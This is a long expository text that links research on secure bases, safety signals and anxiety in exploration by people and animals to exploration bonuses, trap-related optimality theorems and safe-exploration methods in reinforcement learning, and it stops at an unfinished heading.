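Shen and Dayan note that it is hard to prove to an animal that a place will never change. A mouse that stays cautious after hundreds of safe visits may be averse to risk, or it may expect danger later.

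## Safety and anxiety in human exploration

A mouse usually has to approach a new object to find out whether it is dangerous. A child in a strange room may start exploring sooner if a trusted adult is there, even though the child knows no more about the room than it would alone. Psychologists call such an adult a secure base. A safety signal is a cue that harm will not follow, such as a light that comes on only when no electric shock is coming.

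Both differ from the absence of threat. A strange room may contain nothing harmful, but a child who doesn't know that may be too frightened to play in it.

### Exploring with a mother nearby

In 1943 the psychologist Jean Arsenian observed one- and two-year-olds in an unfamiliar room with toys. Children who came in with their mother or another familiar adult mostly played, while many who came in alone cried and hardly touched the toys. The room was equally safe for both groups, so the adult's presence seems to have made the difference, although Arsenian studied only a small number of children.

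Harry Harlow described a similar effect in rhesus monkeys in 1958. He raised them without their mothers but with two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Twice a week for eight weeks, he put each monkey in a strange room with objects that monkeys like to handle, and the cloth dummy was there in every other session. When it was there, the monkeys ran to it and clung. After a few sessions they began leaving it to examine an object and then coming back. When it was absent, they often froze, crouched and rocked, or ran about screaming.

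The comfort depended on a monkey's history with the cloth mother, even though this dummy could not have protected it from anything. Food and soft material do not explain the comfort, because the wire dummy did not calm even the monkeys that had fed from it, and neither did a loose piece of cloth. Four monkeys that had grown up without a dummy were no calmer when the cloth mother was in the room.

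In 1970 Mary Ainsworth and Silvia Bell reported how 56 babies about a year old behaved in an unfamiliar room as their mothers left and returned. Each episode lasted about three minutes. Observers counted the 15-second intervals in which the baby moved about, handled toys or looked at them, up to a maximum of 12 for each activity.

| With the baby, in order | Exploration |
|---|---|
| Mother | Starting level |
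| Mother and a stranger | Fell sharply |
| Stranger | Stayed low |
| Mother | Looking and handling recovered |
| Nobody | Looking and handling fell again |
| Stranger | Lowest level |

Boredom with the toys cannot explain why exploration recovered when the mother returned. Company alone cannot explain it either, because the stranger also tried to interest the babies in the toys and failed. But every baby went through the episodes in the same order, so the low level of exploration at the end may partly reflect built-up distress. Exploration also fell when the stranger joined the mother and baby, so a mother's presence is not always enough to sustain it.

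Babies may explore less without their mother only because separation upsets them, rather than because her presence encourages exploration. James Sorce and Robert Emde tested this in 1981 by keeping the mother in the room throughout. The 15-month-olds whose mothers read a newspaper explored less than those whose mothers were free to respond. Babies seem to need a mother who is available as well as present.

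### Training and testing a safety signal

To train a safety signal, an experimenter first makes an animal or person afraid of something. For example, a shock always follows a tone played alone, but never follows the tone played together with a light. The animal or person then learns that the light means the expected shock will not come.

A simple model adds the fear values of the stimuli present. If the tone has a value of 10 and the tone and light together produce no fear, the light must have a value of −10, which makes it a safety signal. A lamp with no connection to shocks has a value of 0 because it is merely not a threat. Two tests can distinguish the two kinds of stimulus.

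The first test adds the safety light to a different feared cue, such as a buzzer with a value of 8. The buzzer and the lamp together still produce a fear of 8, but the buzzer and the safety light add up to −2, so the animal should not be afraid. The second test pairs the lamp or the safety light with shocks. If each shock adds 2 to a cue's value, the lamp reaches 4 after two shocks and the safety light only after seven.

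In 1969 the psychologist Robert Rescorla argued that researchers need both tests. A light could pass the first just by distracting the animal from the buzzer, and it could pass the second if the animal had learned to ignore it. The same light probably couldn't be both distracting and easy to ignore.

Safety signals can also encourage exploration. Michael Rogan and colleagues reported in 2005 that mice ventured into the centre of an open field more when they heard a tone that had signalled safety.

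A parent is more than a safety signal, because a parent can step in and make the situation safer. A photograph can't, but Erica Hornstein and colleagues found in 2016 that photographs of the people who gave a participant the most support passed both tests for a safety signal without any training. Participants were slow to associate these photographs with shocks, and the photographs reduced their fear of other cues. Participants were not slow in the same way with pictures that were only familiar or rewarding. The experiments measured fear rather than exploration, so they support only part of the comparison between a secure base and a safety signal.

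### Temperament and culture

The psychologist Jerome Kagan argued that a baby's behaviour in Ainsworth's procedure may reflect an inborn fear of unfamiliar things more than its relationship with its mother. Temperament probably affects how upset a baby becomes, but it does not change within minutes, so it cannot by itself explain why the same baby explores less when its mother leaves and more when she returns.

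Kagan's objection matters more for Ainsworth's later work, which classified babies as secure or insecure, mainly by how they behaved when their mothers came back. Dymphna van den Boom tested whether a mother's behaviour affects this classification. She selected 100 babies who had been irritable soon after birth and helped half of their mothers, chosen at random, to notice and respond to their babies' signals. In 1994 she reported that the babies whose mothers had been helped explored more at nine months than the others, and that more of them were secure at a year. Because the mothers were chosen at random, temperament is unlikely to explain the difference.

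Culture is a different problem, because three minutes without a mother may be ordinary for a baby in one culture and alarming in another. Keiko Takahashi found that many Japanese babies, who were rarely apart from their mothers, became extremely upset when left alone. A baby who cries too hard to play may still have a secure base at home. In 2000 Fred Rothbaum and colleagues also objected that treating exploration as the main benefit of security reflects the value Western families place on independence.

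In 1988, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg combined nearly 2,000 Strange Situation classifications from eight countries. Samples from the same country differed from one another more, on average, than countries did, so nationality is a poor guide to how a baby will react. The procedure may still mean different things in different places. Observations of ordinary life avoid its artificial separation of mother and baby. Using such observations, Germán Posada and colleagues reported in 1995 that young children in seven countries used their mothers as a secure base, though to varying degrees.

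### Avoiding uncertainty and avoiding loss

Older children and adults often explore without a parent nearby, and some are much more anxious about it than others. Trait anxiety is a person's usual level of anxiety across situations. Intolerance of uncertainty is a tendency to find uncertainty distressing even when a bad outcome is unlikely. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (Bari and Gershman, 2025) describes an influential theory that this intolerance causes pathological anxiety.

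Avoiding uncertainty is different from avoiding loss. Someone who takes a guaranteed 10 dollars over an even chance of 0 or 24 dollars is avoiding uncertainty, because neither choice can lose money. Someone who accepts that gamble but refuses an even chance of winning 12 dollars or losing 10 seems to give extra weight to the loss.

Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, found that clinically anxious people were more averse to risk than healthy people but no more averse to losses. They point out that anxious people might instead overestimate the chance of the worse outcome. Studies of timid mice face the same difficulty in telling pessimism from risk aversion. Risk aversion may also vary with a person's current state. Sporrer, Johann and colleagues (2024), in *Induced worry increases risk aversion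 in patients with generalized anxiety*, report that making patients worry increased their risk aversion.

In those gambles, people know the odds. Exploration more often involves ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. In *The Computational and Neural Substrates of Ambiguity Avoidance in Anxiety*, 31 people chose between an urn with known contents and one with some information missing. More anxious people avoided the second urn more strongly as the amount of missing information increased (a correlation of 0.36). The sample was small and the evidence modest (*p* = 0.023, in a test that assumed the direction in advance).

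Intolerance of uncertainty could reduce exploration or increase it, because a person who dislikes not knowing what an option will bring can either avoid it or investigate it until they know.

### Directed and random exploration

Researchers often study exploration by having people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. A player who always picks the machine that has paid best so far may never discover that the other is better. In directed exploration, the player favours the machine they know less about. In random exploration, the player chooses less consistently when the machines are harder to judge, and so sometimes tries the one that looks worse.

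Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, combined both in one equation:

chance of choosing machine 1 = Φ(*aV* + *bR* + *cV*/*T*)

*V* is the expected payoff of machine 1 minus that of machine 2. *R* is the relative uncertainty, or how much less certain the player is about machine 1 than machine 2. *T* is the total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. The function Φ converts the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent. The weight *b* measures directed exploration, and *c* measures random exploration. A larger *a* means that choices follow the expected payoffs more closely, regardless of uncertainty.

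In this example, the expected reward from machine 1 is one point lower than from machine 2, and the weights are *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 1.

| Uncertainty about machine 1 | Uncertainty about machine 2 | Chance of choosing machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 41% |

When the payoffs of both machines become more uncertain, random exploration doubles the chance of trying the worse-looking machine. Directed exploration raises that chance further when only machine 1's payoff is uncertain.

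But a player might choose the uncertain machine because they enjoy gambling, not because they want information. The Horizon Task separates these motives by varying how many choices remain. Krueger, Wilson and Cohen explain in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (2017) that the first four choices in each game are fixed, so the player may see one machine once and the other three times. The player then has either one free choice or six. Information is useless when only one choice remains, so directed exploration is how much more often the player chooses the less familiar machine when six remain. If one person's rate of choosing it rises from 40 to 55 percent and another's from 55 to 70, both have the same directed exploration, although the second likes uncertainty more.

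The two kinds of exploration seem to depend on different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration.

### Bodily anxiety and the uncertain machine

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, players saw each machine labelled either "stable", with a fixed average payoff, or "fluctuating", with an average that drifted. The 501 people in the first experiment and 484 in the second also answered questionnaires about anxiety. The researchers used a statistical analysis to group the answers into somatic anxiety (bodily symptoms such as sweating and trembling), cognitive anxiety (worry and intrusive thoughts), negative affect and low self-esteem.

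Only somatic anxiety was associated with less directed exploration in both experiments. The average weight on relative uncertainty was 0.137 in the first experiment and 0.209 in the second. The weight was lower by 0.070 and 0.050, respectively, for each standard deviation increase in somatic anxiety, or about a half and a quarter of the average. At that rate, it would reach zero only about two standard deviations above average anxiety in the first experiment and four in the second. Most of the anxious people were therefore still drawn to the uncertain machine, but less strongly.

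The evidence for this link is fairly weak in each experiment alone (*p* = 0.034 and 0.032), because Fan and colleagues tested 12 associations without correcting for the number of tests. The replication makes the link more convincing, because if none of the 12 associations were real, the chance that any of them would reach significance in the same direction both times would be about 1.5 percent. Players with more somatic anxiety also chose the machine with the higher expected payoff more consistently, and the evidence for that was stronger.

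In the second experiment, players also predicted each machine's next payoff at the end of a block and rated their confidence. Somatically anxious people showed a smaller difference in confidence between a machine they had good reason to be sure about and one they didn't. Fan and colleagues concluded that these people underestimate relative uncertainty, which could explain their choices even if they don't dislike uncertainty. In the last row of the table, a player who perceives an uncertainty difference of 2 as 1 chooses machine 1 only 30 percent of the time, as does a player who perceives the difference correctly but gives it half the weight.

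The confidence ratings came too late to show which explanation is right. Anxious people may also have avoided the ends of the rating scale, which would make their confidence seem to differ less. Fan and colleagues say their design removes the effect of risk aversion, because both kinds of machine had equally noisy payoffs around their averages. But not knowing a machine's current average makes its next payoff harder to predict, so a risk-averse player still had a reason to avoid the fluctuating one.

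### Replications and conflicting results

In *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety*, Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues (2024) predicted that anxious people would explore more. Of the six anxiety studies they found, three reported more exploration and three less.

The findings disagree partly because researchers count different things as exploration. In one of the six studies, anxious people had more "lapses", or choices that did not follow from what they had learned. Lapses can be exploration, but they can also come from inattention. The task included a threat of electric shocks, which may have distracted anxious people more. The Horizon Task gives a purer measure of exploration. *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* (Smith, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) used it and found less directed exploration in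 people with more anxiety, as Fan and colleagues did in their own task.

Clinical results from the same task suggest the opposite. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* (Li, Lavalley and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 patients who had anxiety or depression with 58 healthy people. In one session, a mask made it harder to breathe in, which made the patients moderately anxious. When both groups could breathe normally, the patients showed more directed exploration. When breathing in was harder, the patients' directed exploration score fell from 5.7 to 4.9, while the healthy people's score stayed about the same.

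This suggests that being an anxious person and feeling anxious in the moment can have opposite effects. However, the evidence that the mask affected patients differently was borderline (*p* = 0.048). The healthy people became only mildly anxious, so the experiment could not show how they explore when they are more frightened. Five patients and two healthy people withdrew because of discomfort, and they may have been the people the mask affected most.

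Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested whether such tasks measure a lasting trait. They gave 236 people three slot-machine tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. Agreement between the two sessions for directed exploration was 0.51 in a task like Fan and colleagues' and 0.30 in the Horizon Task. When they combined the tasks to get a better measure, they found no significant link between exploration and anxiety or depression.

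The null result does not refute Fan and colleagues, because they found an effect only for somatic anxiety, whereas Witte and colleagues combined somatic anxiety, cognitive anxiety and depression into a single score. Unreliable measures can also hide real effects. If reliability is 0.51 for the task and 0.8 for a questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.13, and a study would need nearly 500 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But the largest correlation between exploration and anxiety in any single task was positive, at 0.18, which is hard to reconcile with a general decrease in exploration among anxious people.

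Witte and colleagues' simulations also suggest that directed exploration earned no extra points with the payoffs that Fan and colleagues used, so the anxious players who explored less were not necessarily making a mistake. Avoiding uncertainty is not unique to anxious people either. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people usually chose to learn about the option they knew less about, but avoided that option when everything was very uncertain.

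### When the outcomes are losses

Most of these tasks offer only gains, so they may leave out the situations that anxious people fear most. Krueger and colleagues compared gains with losses in the Horizon Task, but did not measure anxiety. The 34 people they analysed used both directed and random exploration about as much with losses as with gains. They also chose the less familiar machine more often when they could lose points, even on the last choice, when they could no longer use what they learned. The prospect of loss therefore doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

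Anxiety may change how people weigh reward against danger. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, people chose between a safe option and one that brought more reward but sometimes a punishment. Those who felt more anxious during the task preferred the safe option slightly more and earned less. The difference grew as punishment became more likely, so they were responding to the danger, not only to the uncertainty.

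Duda, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations*, found a different pattern when every option could cause a loss. They analysed the choices of 223 people among three decks of cards whose odds changed without warning. Each card won 50 points or nothing in one version and lost 50 points or nothing in the other. People with more bodily symptoms of anxiety were more inclined to switch decks after a good result in the loss version than in the gain version. A computer model of their choices suggested that they also began the loss version expecting the odds to change more often.

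People who switch away from a deck that has just spared them a loss may be trying to stay ahead of a danger that seems likely to move, even though their switching looks like exploration. Anxious people's greater tendency to switch after avoiding a loss was a small effect, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation, and they did not switch more after actually losing. Such results also need replication, because several links between anxiety and switching in the first experiment of *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* did not appear in its second.

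### Less exploration or a different kind

In a slot-machine task, a player can learn about a machine only by accepting whatever it pays. Bari and Gershman studied information that carries no such risk. They asked 227 people to imagine waiting in a room for an hour before finding out whether they would win or lose 1,000 dollars. Participants could learn the result immediately for 0, 5 or 100 dollars, but could not change it. People with more somatic anxiety were more willing to pay, while people with more negative affect were less willing.

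The same kind of anxiety was therefore associated with less exploration of uncertain machines and more desire for information. Bari and Gershman suggest that the price of information may explain the difference. Somatically anxious people wanted the information less when it was free, and Bari and Gershman say it was free in Fan and colleagues' task. But exploring in that task was not really free, because trying a machine that seems worse usually means earning fewer points. Their other suggestion is more convincing. They cite a 2020 experiment by Daniel Bennett and colleagues in which anxious people paid more for information and, separately, avoided options with highly variable outcomes.

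An experiment could test these explanations by letting people either play a machine with uncertain payouts or watch it pay out without winning or losing anything, because each explanation predicts a different pattern in anxious people.

| Effect of anxiety | Playing the uncertain machine | Watching it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses exploration in general | Less | Less |
| Makes people avoid uncertain outcomes but want information | Less | More |
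| Makes people underestimate uncertainty | Less | Less, unless the experimenter points out the uncertainty |

The evidence does not fit the second row perfectly. In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat* (Trier, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), people played a fish that could eat, hide or look around for predators. Looking took time but did not itself put the fish in more danger, so anxious people who wanted information should have looked more. In the second of two samples, of 702 people, those with more somatic anxiety instead tended to report that worry made them check less, and predators caught them more often. Trier and colleagues had also expected people's intolerance of uncertainty to affect how they divided their time between eating, looking and hiding, but found no such link in that sample.

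## Optimism under uncertainty in reinforcement learning

Slot-machine tasks like Fan and colleagues' come from a problem in statistics called the multi-armed bandit. The obvious strategy is to play each machine once and then always choose the one with the best average so far, but this can leave an agent stuck on a worse machine. Suppose one machine pays 1 unit 90 percent of the time and another pays 1 unit 60 percent of the time. There is a 6 percent chance that the better machine pays nothing on its first try while the worse one pays out. The agent would then play the worse machine forever, because the better machine's average would stay at zero.

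Designers therefore give agents a reason to try unfamiliar options. One way is optimism under uncertainty, where the agent treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as it plausibly could be. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an optimistic agent chooses an option because it has given high rewards, because the agent has rarely tried it, or both, and that either is a good reason to choose it.

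### The upper-confidence rule

The best-known optimistic rule comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, who simplified earlier work by Lai, Robbins and Agrawal. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent chooses the option with the highest score:

score = mean + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of trials so far, *n* is the number of those trials that used that option, and the square root is the exploration bonus. The table shows the scores of two options at *t* = 102.

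| Option | Mean reward | Trials | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.45 |

The agent chooses B, although B has yielded less reward. If B's mean stays at 0.3, the agent chooses it 36 times in a row before B's score falls below A's. The agent never stops choosing B permanently, because ln *t* keeps growing and slowly raises the score of any option the agent isn't choosing.

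Auer and colleagues measured such mistakes by regret, the expected loss from not always choosing the best option. If two options differ by 0.2 units, they proved that their algorithm's regret is at most about 550 units over a million trials, compared with 100,000 for an agent that chooses at random. Lai and Robbins had already proved that, under mild conditions, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials. Even an excellent learner therefore has to keep trying worse options, though less and less often.

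### A small chance of destruction

Now suppose that each trial of B has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent. The agent has about a 70 percent chance of surviving those 36 trials (0.99^36). The danger does not lower B's score, because the score depends only on the mean reward and the two counts. A surviving agent has a record only of trials it survived, so B scores 2.45, the same as a harmless option with the same record.

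Counting destruction as a very bad reward can make matters worse. If a designer sets its value at −1,000, possible rewards range from −1,000 to 1. That range is 1,001 times as wide as before, so the bonus must be 1,001 times as large for the same proof to work. If B's mean again stays at 0.3 while the agent survives, the agent chooses B 98 times in a row and has a 37 percent chance of surviving. This happens because the possibility of a terrible outcome increases the uncertainty, and the rule favors uncertain options.

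Random exploration ignores danger too. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, the best performer was usually a well-tuned rule that mostly chose the option with the highest average reward but sometimes chose at random. When choosing at random, such a rule would be as likely to pick a deadly option as a harmless one.

### Counting visits and measuring surprise

A robot or game-playing program faces many more situations than a slot-machine player, and each action affects what it meets next. A count-based bonus extends the same idea to such agents:

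bonus = β / √(number of visits)

With β set to 1, the agent receives a bonus of 1 the first time it visits a situation and 0.1 the hundredth time. In a complex environment the agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so in 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues estimated how familiar each screen of a video game was and converted that estimate into an approximate count. The bonus helped a program explore many more rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of deadly hazards. Dying did not stop the program from exploring, because the game always started again.

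A prediction-error bonus instead rewards the agent when it wrongly predicts what happens next. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such curious agents in the early 1990s, before turning to learning progress. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) describes the main criticism, that random events keep earning the bonus. The usual formula also squares the error, which removes the difference between good and bad surprises. An agent that expects 0 earns the same bonus of 25 whether it gains 5 units or loses 5.

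Agents that seek surprise can still learn to avoid dying. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained programs to play video games with prediction error as their only reward. The programs tended to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. Their apparent caution depended entirely on the start being predictable, and the same reward would have encouraged dying if it had led somewhere unfamiliar.

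Exploration bonuses remain in use. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the upper-confidence rule and justifies the bonus as a likely upper limit on the error in the estimated reward. In 2025 Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos used a similar bonus to train language models on mathematics problems, rewarding final answers that a model had rarely given before. A wrong answer does no damage in this setting, and the model tries again.

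### When every mistake can be undone

Optimism is a sound policy if the agent can recover from every mistake. A disappointing trial then loses the agent a little reward but gives it information it can use for the rest of its life. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 if it acts suitably. A trap, such as death or breakage, violates this assumption.

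Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a trap where the reward is always 0. No learning rule can help, because the agent learns which door is safe only by going through one, and it cannot come back. If each door is equally likely to be the trap, every strategy fails half the time.

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising expected total reward can express any goal. On this assumption, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that maximises long-run reward has a reason to avoid any state that ends its rewards, but it can act on a trap's low value only if it knows or suspects that the trap is there. An optimistic agent gives an unopened door the best value that its evidence allows.

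### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

With traps, nobody can guarantee that an agent will do as well as if it had known everything from the start. Asymptotic optimality is a more lenient standard. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up:

best possible value from here − agent's value from here → 0

This standard is lenient enough that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, since nothing it could do there would be better. Yet Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to meet it with probability 1 in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate) will be destroyed or incapacitated if its actual environment is dangerous enough.

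The proof starts from an agent that stops trying something. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. Suppose an agent has jumped off a high wall nine times and then stops, although it keeps passing the wall. Its experience so far also fits another computable world, identical except that a tenth jump brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would miss the best possible outcome every time it walked past, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart without jumping, so to be asymptotically optimal it must jump a tenth time. The same reasoning applies to every later jump and to any other course of action a program could specify.

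The argument needs two assumptions about the agent's actual world. The first, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that already had such a reward would have nothing to gain from another jump. The second is that a recognisable opportunity keeps recurring in which some course of action would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability, such as 1 percent. An agent that keeps taking such opportunities has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 of them, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

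The agent escapes destruction only if those opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to destroy itself. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program. It would also be misleading if someone had just fenced off the only wall.

Agents that meet the standard exist, at least as mathematical designs. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which world it is in. The later paper reports tests of simplified versions of Inq and two similar agents in a simulated grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that imposed a penalty of 30 units at every later step. The agents initially assigned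 a 1 in 4 probability to any given cell holding a trap, but they still explored until they fell into one.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not directly cover agents that use the upper-confidence rule, since that rule has no obvious extension to every computable environment. Like the doomed agents in the theorem, however, these agents never permanently stop trying any option.

The theorem also gives no time limit. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and the action destroys it 1 percent of the time. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but the chance of this happening is only about 13 percent within a million steps and does not reach one half until about 10^30 steps. An agent with a short working life may therefore be in little danger if its exploration becomes rare enough.

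In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader also objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know that this will not happen. Michael Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure it won't, and that more realistic uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reader is right that an agent can stop trying things if it rules out enough strange worlds, but this makes the agent safer only if its beliefs about the remaining worlds are right.

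An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs can also decide that exploration is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues' paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent should then stop trying the second action, although it may miss a lasting reward.

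### Resetting a simulated agent

The theorem assumes that the world never restarts, but many agents learn in simulations that do. If a simulated car crashes, the program puts it back on the road, and the agent keeps what it learned from the crash. Cohen and colleagues list simulation among the existing approaches to safe exploration. With unlimited resets, a fatal mistake still sets the agent back, but the agent can learn from it and try again, so optimism makes sense again.

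This defence fails if the simulation omits a danger. Suppose a simulator treats ice as ordinary road, and a car crosses it safely 10,000 times. The car's exploration bonus for icy road shrinks almost to zero and its reward estimate for that road is high, so it treats real ice as safe and drives onto it. More practice in the simulator would strengthen this error.

Resets also don't protect an agent that keeps exploring after it leaves the simulation. Engineers may be able to rebuild a wrecked robot and restore its program from a saved copy, but they cannot undo an injury to a bystander. A reset makes a mistake recoverable only if it restores everything that matters, including the world around the agent.

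Parents do something similar, without a reset, for their children. Cohen and colleagues write that parents make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a child might break an arm while exploring but won't break their neck.

### Agents with a Wundt curve

Some designers have used the inverted U that Berlyne took from Wundt in place of a bonus that always rises with novelty. Rob Saunders and John Gero used such a curve around 2001 to keep design programs focused on novel designs. Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher adapted it for characters in computer games, such as blacksmiths that find new tasks for themselves. In *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents*, the curve's output is the reward from which a character learns.

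Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, gives the formula, which subtracts a negative response to novelty from a positive one, as Berlyne did. With illustrative settings and novelty *N* between 0 and 1, it becomes

interest = S(10(2*N* − 0.5)) − S(10(2*N* − 1.5))

where S is the logistic function. Novelty falls each time the character meets similar events and recovers when it has not met them for a while. Suppose a blacksmith character touches a hot forge repeatedly, and each touch reduces the novelty by 30 percent.

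| Touch | Novelty | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The third burn earns the character more than 140 times the reward of the first. Touching a harmless curtain would earn the same rewards, because the formula contains no term for harm. Merrick describes low interest in very novel events as a kind of caution in unfamiliar situations, but this caution fades with familiarity even if the thing does damage every time. The practical purpose of the low interest was to stop characters from pursuing random events from which they could learn little.

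Merrick's 2010 experiment suggests that the falling arm of the Wundt curve may not be needed even to keep a robot from seeking noise. She tested different rewards on a crab-like Lego robot, with five half-hour runs for each. Rewarding novelty worked at least as well as rewarding interest, despite noisy sensors, though none of the rewards taught the robot to walk. She suggested that random readings recur too rarely for the robot to learn to seek them.

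In that experiment the curve was lowest for very familiar things. When Merrick used a curve without this penalty for familiarity, the robot never moved, because its starting posture still earned a tiny positive reward, more than the zero it had assigned to every untried posture. An observer might have called the robot timid, although nothing in its program represented danger.

These agents also compute interest only after an event has happened, so a low reward for strangeness comes too late if the first encounter is fatal. The mice in Akiti and colleagues' model instead begin with an estimate of threat, which can make them cautious before anything has hurt them.

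## Ways of building caution into artificial exploration

To be cautious before its first accident, a machine needs help from its designer, such as a measure of harm, a safe place to start, a safe way of acting or someone to ask. A designer who knows less about the dangers has fewer methods to choose from.

### A limit on harm

A common approach is to add a second score. Besides its reward, the agent receives a cost whenever it does something harmful, and it has to

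maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below *d*

Here *d* is a limit that the designer chooses. Computer scientists call this constrained reinforcement learning. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, describe a common way to solve the problem, which combines the two scores:

combined score = reward − λ × (cost − *d*)

The algorithm adjusts λ until the agent stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 units of harm. A reckless way of driving earns a reward of 10 and does 8 units of harm, while a careful way earns 7 and does 4. The reckless way scores higher when λ is 0, by 10 to 7, but the careful way scores higher when λ is 1, by 8 to 7. With an ordinary penalty, the designer would have to guess how much reward a unit of harm should cancel.

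A limit on expected cost still allows rare disasters. If one run in a hundred has a cost of 400 and the others have none, the average is 4, which is under the limit. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, also point out that most safety guarantees hold only on average or only once learning has finished, so an agent may crash many times during training.

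Mani and colleagues try to reduce harm during training. Before each update, their method searches for a slightly altered version of the agent that would do worse, and calculates the improvement from that version. This gives rare unsafe actions more influence on what the agent learns. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every version of the agent tried in training stays within its limits. However, the permitted chance of failure adds up, so one in a million per update becomes one in a thousand after a thousand updates.

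All these methods need someone to define what counts as harm. In a standard simulated test, the program adds 1 to a harm score when a robot hits a vase or enters a hazard zone. A hazard that nobody listed adds nothing to the score, however strange it looks. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise assumes that the designer has written the limits as equations.

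### Growing outward from safe ground

A rover on Mars can't learn about cliffs by falling off them. In Murali and colleagues' method, it starts on ground that its designers know is safe. It can measure the safety of the place where it stands, with some error, and it knows the greatest amount, *L*, by which safety can change per metre. A new place counts as safe if

lowest plausible safety at a known place − *L* × distance ≥ safety threshold

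Suppose the threshold is 0, the rover's present position is certain to score at least 6, and *L* is 2. Everywhere within 3 metres is therefore safe. The rover can go to the edge of that area, take a measurement and extend the area. It heads for the places on the edge where the score is most uncertain, so uncertainty still guides its exploration, but only within ground already classed as safe.

The guarantee depends on *L*. If safety could really change by 4 per metre, a place 2.5 metres away that the rover had classed as safe might score −4.

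The method also admits a place only if the rover can reach it and get back, because a safe place, such as the flat floor of a pit, may have no way out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used the same requirement in an earlier Mars simulation, and added a margin by setting the slope limit at 25 degrees for a rover that could climb 30. On Martian terrain data and artificial grids, Murali and colleagues' method found nearly three times as many safe places as an older method, without entering an unsafe one.

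*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) drops the rover study's assumption that the result of each movement is known exactly, and tests its method on simulated drones and racing cars. Under every model of the vehicle that fits the data so far, each plan must leave the vehicle able to return to a known safe set, though it doesn't have to do so. But the vehicle can never discover safe options that can be reached only through unsafe ones, just as a rat that will not cross open ground never finds the grain on the other side.

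### A bold planner with a cautious fallback

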